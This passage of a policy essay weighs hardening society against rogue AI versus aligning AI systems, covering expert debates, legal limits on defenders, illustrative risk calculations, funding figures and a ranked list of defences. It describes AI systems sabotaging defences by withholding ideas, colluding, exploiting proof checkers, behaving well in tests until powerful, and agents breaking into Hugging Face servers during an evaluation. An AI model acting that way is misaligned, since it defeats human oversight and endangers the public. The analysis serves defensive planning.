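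Kokotajlo expects that sabotage would be easy to hide. An AI company could generously fund many defensive projects but leave out the few that would stop its AI. Outsiders might have chosen different projects, but they would have no agreed standard for showing that the company's choice was suspicious. In reply, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The test can't reveal a withheld idea if the experts missed it too, and Davidson doubts that a company would put in the effort.

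He also asked why misaligned AIs would always side with one another. One of them could report the rest for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make their offers believable, while AIs plotting to overthrow the law could not use these to back their promises to each other. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion with Kokotajlo, supports offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. People might not offer enough, or might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth if the AIs accused each other in technical arguments that no human could follow. Davidson thinks people could understand some evidence, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself to outside computers.

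Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found no agent that tried to alert a human, which gives some reason for pessimism about informers. But nobody had offered the agents a reward or an obvious way to report what they saw. Developers could test whether either would make a difference.

### A defender that has to obey the law

Barten and Martin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that even a loyal defending AI would be at a disadvantage, because its owners have to obey the law. An attacking AI can run on hacked servers, spend stolen money and deceive people. A defending AI that hacked the same servers to remove the attacker would expose its owners to prosecution.

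A defending AI could take any of five legal forms. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little elsewhere. A police force has wider powers, but only within its own country and after someone breaks the law. An army can act abroad but may start a war, and a secret service can act there covertly but may be discovered. An AI that works as part of a country's highest authority can do whatever the constitution allows, but people must trust it almost completely. If an attacker had copies in fifty countries, none of these forms would give a defender lawful access to them all. An AI that gained power through persuasion and honest trade might not break any law until it was too late to stop it.

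Defenders have some advantages, since they can openly raise money, hire staff, speak to the public and ask the authorities for help. Governments can also authorise more active defence. In 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers in the United States without first asking their owners. Using a similar procedure against rogue AI would require agreements between countries, because the court's authority ended at the border.

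Barten and Martin also propose a "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, good defences in the other fields don't matter. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, but it helps explain why defence in depth can disappoint. Extra barriers multiply the protection only if the attacker has to pass them all. If the attacker can choose among five fields, and the defences in each have an independent 95% chance of holding, all five hold only 77% of the time (0.95^5).

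They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, while the balance for information is unclear. They acknowledge that these ratings are speculative, and they don't say who would win overall. Their legal argument is more convincing, but it applies mainly to hunting down rogue AIs, because a hospital that installs air filters or a utility that disconnects its pumps from the internet doesn't need a foreign court's permission.

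### Defences that people can check

People can reduce their dependence on a defender they don't trust by buying from several suppliers. On Ethereum, for example, different teams write the programs that keep the network running, so that one team's mistake doesn't affect everybody. More than 70% of the network once relied on a single program, Prysm, but its share had fallen below 45% by late 2023. Buterin credits deliberate effort for the drop, not market forces. He also took this experience as a warning about relying on a balance between superintelligent AIs, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance. His 2025 reply, which counts on the second-strongest AI to install protections, assumes that the strongest doesn't pull ahead in this way.

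Suppliers also need to have different weaknesses. Three companies that build their products on the same AI model provide little protection against a flaw in that model. A government could require that the AI reviewing its critical software come from a different developer than the AI that wrote it, and have people inspect a random sample of the work.

People could also ask an AI for mathematical proofs that its work is sound. But Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, warned that a superintelligence would design its proofs to exploit bugs in the program that checks them, or people's misunderstanding of what it had proved. Using several checkers written independently by different people would make bugs harder to exploit, especially if the checkers were short enough to read in full and were written before the AI existed. Misunderstandings are more worrying. An AI could correctly prove that a valve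 obeys only authorised commands after persuading an engineer to use a bad definition of "authorised". People would have to write such definitions themselves and keep them simple.

Some of the best defences, such as air filters, relief valves, data diodes and hand-operated switches, don't need AI to run. An AI might still design a bad filter, but a technician can measure the particles in the air on each side of it. If people choose defences that are hard to invent but easy to test, sabotage becomes much harder to hide. A dangerous AI also can't sabotage the design of anything installed before it existed. None of this helps if the AI withholds an idea that nobody else has had, because there is no product to test.

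### How far ahead the strongest AI is

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree more about which scenario to expect than about what would happen in each one. Buterin says his arguments get stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees. Both also think defence would be very difficult if one AI were far ahead.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how likely such a lead is and how large it would have to be to matter. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much, and that careful developers would fall more than three months behind because making an AI safe takes time. Davidson replied that six months shouldn't matter much, since the attacker and the defenders would both need years to build physical infrastructure.

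How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an AI six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long (2^(6/4.7)). If the length doubled every month in a very fast takeoff, the same lead would make them 64 times as long. Defenders who prepare well might cope with the smaller gap, but not with the larger one. Davidson's reply holds best for attacks that need factories, and worst for hacking and persuasion, which don't.

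| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Several comparable AIs** | Buterin's case is strongest: defenders have good tools and time to use them | Existing defences matter most, and a pause in computing could buy time |
| **One AI far ahead** | People have time to build, but should favour defences they can test themselves | Kokotajlo's case is strongest: almost everything depends on whether the leading AI is aligned |

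Gatekeepers are most useful when defences aren't ready, because a delay gives people time to build those defences. In a slow takeoff, defenders could gradually rely less on customer checks as software and buildings improved. In a fast one, they might have little besides the checks and chip controls already in place. That is a reason to prepare Buterin's computing pause early, even if nobody ever uses it.

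The table assumes that comparable AIs don't collude. If several misaligned systems cooperate against people, defenders face the same problem as with one AI far ahead, no matter how many companies built them. If even one capable system is loyal, the others have a real opponent. Davidson therefore argues that, if Buterin is right, there is much more hope for a world where only one laboratory solves alignment. Buterin's view also gives that laboratory's rivals, and their governments, a reason not to merge everything into a single project.

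## Is hardening more tractable than aligning every system?

Even if one developer learns to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, others may not bother, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to do something else. A plan to align every system therefore depends on people who may be careless or hostile. Hardening avoids that problem, but it requires protecting a very large number of laboratories, power stations, banks and computers.

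### Reasons to start with hardening

Hardening works no matter who built the AI, and most of it also works against people who misuse AI. It is useful even if no rogue AI ever appears, since a patched server keeps out ransomware gangs and clean air reduces flu. Much of it needs no scientific breakthrough. For example, engineers already know how to protect an administrator's account with a passkey, but nobody knows how to verify that a very capable AI is aligned.

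Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable". He contrasts it with slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, and with solving alignment, which remains technically uncertain. But he acknowledges that regulating dual-use technologies, such as equipment for engineering pathogens, is politically harder than improving security, and that preparing for large emergency shutdowns is also politically difficult. He adds that many measures would have little effect unless countries worldwide adopted them. The remaining easy measures are mostly ones that owners can take on their own property, such as fitting a manual shutdown control.

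Hardening may avoid a political fight and still fail because it requires so much ordinary administration. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* they call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". The government has done so little, they explain, because legislators have to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get warnings to thousands of schools and hospitals. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with much less help.

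### Defences downstream of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that the main defences against misuse must be downstream of the model, where an attacker would use it.

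A model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask an AI to summarise an employee's public profile, then ask it to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's software, which the model can't access. Training the model to refuse all requests for persuasive emails would hinder criminals but also make it useless to honest marketing departments. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still value alignment, which they say reduces harmful outputs and deters casual attackers.

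The argument from missing context doesn't apply to a rogue AI, because it would make the plan itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the same downstream defences would also protect people from misaligned systems. They expect organisations to give an AI access to important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. For example, if a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

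An AI could pass these early tests by behaving well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help developers detect it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes that controlling AI without aligning it can make it safe enough. It also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's views that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

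The attack on Hugging Face counts against the idea that AI systems will gain access only as they earn trust. The agents broke into the company's servers during an evaluation, when developers hope to discover dangerous behaviour safely. The attack also supports the case for downstream defences, because Hugging Face noticed the breach and locked out the remaining agents before OpenAI's security team knew about it.

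Narayanan and Kapoor also draw encouragement from the history of cybersecurity. When the first worms spread across the internet, attackers briefly had an enormous advantage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders responded with safer browsers and operating systems, better patching, and payments to people who reported flaws. They also adopted fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale people can't match, and anyone can download them. This is good evidence that defenders can benefit from a tool that attackers also have, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a fuzzer can't use the flaw it finds to enter a network, steal passwords and rent a server.

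Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals fall into four groups, three of which they expect to help however AI develops. These include protecting democratic institutions, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early-warning systems. The fourth group includes releasing open models and making AI widely available to defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue this group cautiously, because it might make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

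Gruetzemacher takes superintelligence seriously and still wants many of the same security improvements as Narayanan and Kapoor. This agreement is better evidence that the improvements are politically easy than his own assertion is, because governments could act without first settling whether superintelligence is possible. The agreement doesn't extend to every measure. Narayanan and Kapoor consider US export controls on chips a modest intervention, but they think the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of wide use.

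### Reasons to put alignment first

A rogue AI needs to find only one serious flaw. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites where an intruder could do terrible harm, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a flaw that the AI can find and use. The chance that at least one site has such a flaw is 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). A very capable AI might find that site easily, while the country would have to check all 1,000.

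Alignment work is more concentrated than hardening. A few companies train the most capable models, and if one of them aligns a model well, every copy is aligned until someone changes it. By contrast, a hospital that divides its network protects mainly itself. Better AI also weakens existing defences, whereas a system that stayed aligned as it improved wouldn't attack anyone, however capable it became. Whether alignment would survive such improvement is a major open question.

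Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists alignment and control first among his 11 priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. He argues that losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI is a mistake people can make only once. Developers will also use each generation of AI to build and align the next, so they need to trust the current generation before AI starts to speed up AI research. Defenders would need trustworthy systems too, since a misaligned AI could sabotage the defences it helped to design.

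Besides alignment, Todd's list of priorities includes an off-switch, ways to track computing power, and defences against engineered pandemics, which he describes as "unusually tractable". He chose priorities that people with very different views about AI would expect to help, or at least do little harm.

It would be hard to show that a strategy relying only on alignment had worked. To be 95% confident that fewer than one system in 1,000 would go rogue, developers would have to observe about 3,000 independent systems without any failures, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. Even that would be convincing only if the systems behaved in tests as they would later. Some models can recognise a test, and a misaligned one might then hide how it would otherwise behave.

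*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds societal resilience as a fourth research area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, the development of safe systems, and control after deployment. The new edition still recommends alignment and control research, and it doesn't claim that resilience could replace either. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including employees of leading AI companies and government safety institutes.

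Casper and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If developers don't use the methods they already have, a breakthrough in alignment wouldn't by itself make every system safe. Governments would still have to persuade or force the least careful developers to adopt it. Hardening has a similar problem, because some owners don't install patches. But a hospital that doesn't install them mostly endangers itself and its patients, whereas a careless developer could release a system that endangers everyone.

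### A calculation with two factors

Both approaches reduce the chance that an AI ends up with decisive resources. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how they combine.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems capable enough to be dangerous, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of going rogue. As with the 1,000 sites, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Suppose also that each rogue AI has a 10% chance of gaining decisive resources. The chance that a given system does both is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, so:

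P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Alignment lowers the 0.1% and hardening lowers the 10%. These two numbers enter the formula only as a product, so halving either one helps equally.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Halve the chance that each system goes rogue | 4.9% |
| Halve the chance that each rogue AI succeeds | 4.9% |
| Halve both | 2.5% |
| Halve both, but with ten times as many systems | 22% |

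The last row shows the danger of letting dangerous capabilities spread. If the number of capable systems grows tenfold, halving both chances is far from enough to keep the overall risk from rising.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to treating any of these figures as estimates. Car insurers can calculate risks from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable record or model for an AI takeover, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is sound, so the 9.5% shouldn't guide anyone's budget. The calculation is still useful for finding which assumptions matter, the most important being independence.

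Suppose first that all 1,000 systems run on the same model, which has a flaw that makes them go rogue together. Halving each AI's chance of success from 10% to 5% would make almost no difference, because with 1,000 independent attempts, at least one would almost certainly still succeed. People would have to prevent the shared flaw or make each AI's chance of success far smaller. This case is plausible, because nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model.

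Suppose instead that the defences fail together. There is a 10% chance that society has left a gap any rogue AI could use, and otherwise none can succeed. With a 63% chance that at least one system goes rogue, the chance of catastrophe is 6.3%. Halving the chance of a gap reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.2%, while halving each system's chance of going rogue reduces it only to 3.9%. Hardening is slightly more useful here because closing one gap stops every rogue AI.

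Alignment and hardening could also fail together, if the systems hardest to align are the hardest to stop. Suppose ten of the 1,000 systems are much more capable than the rest. Each of the ten has a 5% chance of going rogue and, if it does, a 50% chance of success. The other 990 have low enough chances of both to keep the averages across all 1,000 systems at 0.1% and 10%. The chance of catastrophe still rises from 9.5% to 26%.

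In this case, defences that halve the other 990 systems' chances of success but do nothing against the best ten reduce the total only from 26% to 24%. Halving the chance that each of the ten goes rogue reduces the total to 16%. Alignment work is therefore most valuable for the few most capable systems, because hardening is least reliable against them and only a few developers need to be persuaded. Hardening is most valuable against the many weaker systems, including modified open-weight models, because nobody can align them all.

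### Which factor costs less to halve

Nobody knows how much it would cost to halve either number, but spending would probably produce results in a different pattern for each. The first steps in hardening are cheap, such as taking an unnecessary printer-management program off the internet. Later steps are expensive, such as replacing industrial controllers or fitting air filters in millions of buildings. In alignment, a large research effort might produce nothing for years and then a method that works for many models.

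Suppose, for illustration, that halving the risk through hardening costs £1 billion the first time and three times as much each time after that, while each halving through alignment costs £5 billion. The cheapest plan is to harden twice, for £1 billion and then £3 billion, and then switch to alignment, because a third round of hardening would cost £9 billion. In practice, a government would have to start alignment research before it finished hardening, because the research may take years to produce anything.

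Progress in hardening is also easier to measure. Officials can count the vulnerable servers visible from the internet, send test orders to DNA suppliers, or time how long a utility takes to switch to manual control. They can use the results to check whether last year's spending fixed the problems found then, but not to predict how a superintelligent attacker would fare. Such tests measure what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation to a given level of AI capability, so officials would have to repeat them as attackers improved.

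### What people have paid for so far

Some governments and companies are paying for hardening, as one would expect if it were as easy to support as Gruetzemacher suggests, but it is hard to work out how much they spend. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. Judging by their titles, about four concern the security of computer systems, telecoms networks or hazardous industrial sites. Others deal with disinformation, AI in courts, and privacy risks from wearable devices. None of the titles mentions DNA orders, identity checks, access to chips or shutting down an AI that has escaped.

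AISI received over 300 applications. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82, and AISI turned down 62 of those. Some may have been poor, but there seem to have been more plausible projects than AISI had money to fund.

AISI launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, nearly four times the total for the resilience grants. The project offered grants of up to £1 million. But it is only one programme, and developers don't publish comparable accounts of their own alignment spending, so nobody knows how worldwide spending on alignment and resilience compares.

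The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several other commitments. Microsoft and OpenAI's $2 million Societal Resilience Fund supports work such as marking AI-generated media and teaching people about risks. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience. If most of that went to resilience, it would exceed all the other programmes combined, but the share could be small.

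| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI's fund | $2 million | Marking AI-generated media, public education |
| AISI's resilience grants | Up to £4 million | 20 varied projects |
| AISI's Alignment Project | £15 million at launch | Alignment research |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million from two AI companies | Vaccine research and preventing biological misuse |
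| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Resilience and other causes |
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years pledged | Data centres and other infrastructure for AI |

At its planned rate, OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project would spend the equivalent of AISI's 20 resilience grants in less than half an hour. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on his whole list of priorities, compared with more than 100,000 working to speed up AI.

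These figures make hardening look more neglected than it is, because most of it is done under other names. The research company Gartner put worldwide spending on information security at about $213 billion in 2025. Nearly all of that was for protection against people, but the same passkeys and network gateways would also obstruct an AI. Alignment has no such older industry behind it, so an extra £1 million would increase spending on alignment by a much larger proportion than spending on cybersecurity. Within cybersecurity, the money would do the most good where ordinary customers don't pay for protection, such as in volunteer-run software or small water utilities.

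Government research can fill some of those gaps. DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to translate C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. If this works well, owners of old software could remove this class of flaws without rewriting each program by hand. This would be unusually efficient hardening, since one tool could protect thousands of organisations.

Other official action in 2026 has been limited to advice. In May, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury jointly warned that leading models' cyber abilities already exceed those of a skilled human practitioner. They asked financial firms to improve their handling of vulnerabilities, oversight of suppliers and ability to recover, but introduced no new rules. In November, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* called on Congress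 and the US administration to make the resilience of critical infrastructure a central aim of AI security policy. It made 18 recommendations after discussions with nearly 70 participants. The coalition represents companies that sell security for industrial equipment, so it would benefit if the government agreed.

DNA screening is a better test of how quickly hardening can happen, because it is cheap, popular and technically simple compared with most measures. Binding US rules will take full effect about two decades after the first screening software appeared, and they cover only federally funded research. If one of the easiest measures takes that long, Gruetzemacher's phrase "immediately actionable" applies better to starting the work than to finishing it.

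The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions tax credits and advance market commitments as ways to encourage companies to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that meets a certain standard before anyone has made it. For example, a promise to buy a million comfortable, reusable respirators would give manufacturers a reason to design them before a pandemic. The report also finds that many resilience measures for AI are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, so someone would have to pay for testing to find out whether more spending on hardening worked.

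Hardening also raises the question of who should pay. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* warns that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, and that technology companies have used the term in promotional material and when opposing regulation. Asking a school to become resilient can shift the cost of an AI company's mistake onto people who had no part in it. A levy on developers could fund some of the school's defences, but it would require the political fight that supporters of hardening hope to avoid.

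### Four tests for setting priorities

Limited money makes the order of the work important. Four tests can help to set it.

A government can first ask whether a measure protects a chokepoint, since guarding a few suppliers is easier than guarding every customer. It can also ask whether the measure would be useful without a rogue AI. If so, the money won't be wasted even if the threat never appears, and owners have a reason to maintain the protection. How long a measure takes also matters, because quick ones protect people sooner and slow ones have to start earlier.

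The hardest test of a hardening measure is whether it would hold against an attacker much more intelligent than its designers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests meeting this test by deciding in advance what a system must never be able to do. Air traffic controllers might save lives if they could fly a straying aircraft remotely, but an attacker could use the same connection to crash one. Leaving out the connection prevents that attack, however clever the attacker is. Paper ballots similarly limit what a hacker can do to an election.

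| Priority | Field | Chokepoint? | Pays off anyway? | How long? | Holds against a much smarter attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | Partly, but there are many DNA suppliers | Yes, in natural epidemics | A year or more for screening, longer for clean air | Screening poorly, masks and filters fairly well |
| 2 | Networks | Rarely | Yes, against criminals every day | Months for basic security, decades for old equipment | Software poorly, mechanical limits well |
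| 3 | Shutdown | Yes, while the AI is in a few buildings | Food and power reserves do, off-switches rarely | Months for one site, years for a country | Only before the AI spreads |
| 4 | Computing | Yes for large amounts, no for small ones | A little | Years, as new chips replace old ones | Partly, since the AI still needs chips |
| 5 | Money | No | Yes, though most criminals keep their money | Most controls already exist | Poorly |

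This order is a judgement, because the tests don't produce a score and people would weigh them differently. Biology comes first mainly because one successful pathogen could be enough to coerce governments. Masks and clean air also work without anyone having to identify or outthink the attacker. Within biology, a country should fund both screening and preparation, because screening is cheaper and quicker but easier to deceive.

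Networks come second because so many other defences depend on them. An AI that controls a hospital's computers could interfere with its response to an epidemic, and one inside a cloud company could use its chips without paying for them. Basic security will stop weaker attackers and make the most capable ones work harder, though it won't keep them out. Before trying to perfect everything else, utilities should put mechanical limits on the few controls that can destroy equipment or kill people.

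Preparing for shutdown ranks above screening computing power because it would also help when the AI is running on its developer's own chips, where customer checks are no use. Installing off-switches at the largest data centres would be a small project compared with changing the world's chip supply, and reserves of food and backup power would also help people through storms.

Computing power ranks fourth of the five even though it has the best chokepoint. Controls on chips work well against an AI that needs 100,000 of them, but badly against one that can do its damage with a few dozen. They also do the least for people if no rogue AI appears. They would rank first if governments decided to slow AI development, because governments couldn't enforce a slowdown without knowing who had the chips.

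Financial controls rank last because extra effort there would probably achieve little. Banks already spend heavily to catch criminals, who still keep nearly all their income, and an AI could do serious harm with a sum too small to stand out. Governments should keep the existing controls, especially the ability to freeze stolen funds quickly, but extra funding would do more elsewhere.

The order also depends on how much time is available. If a dangerous system might escape within a year, a government should start with basic network security and off-switches, because air filters for a whole country wouldn't be ready. With ten years, it could add clean-air requirements to building codes and replace old controllers as they wore out, which would cost much less than replacing them all in an emergency. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that superintelligence isn't coming could ignore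 the last column. Networks would then probably come first, since criminals attack them every day.
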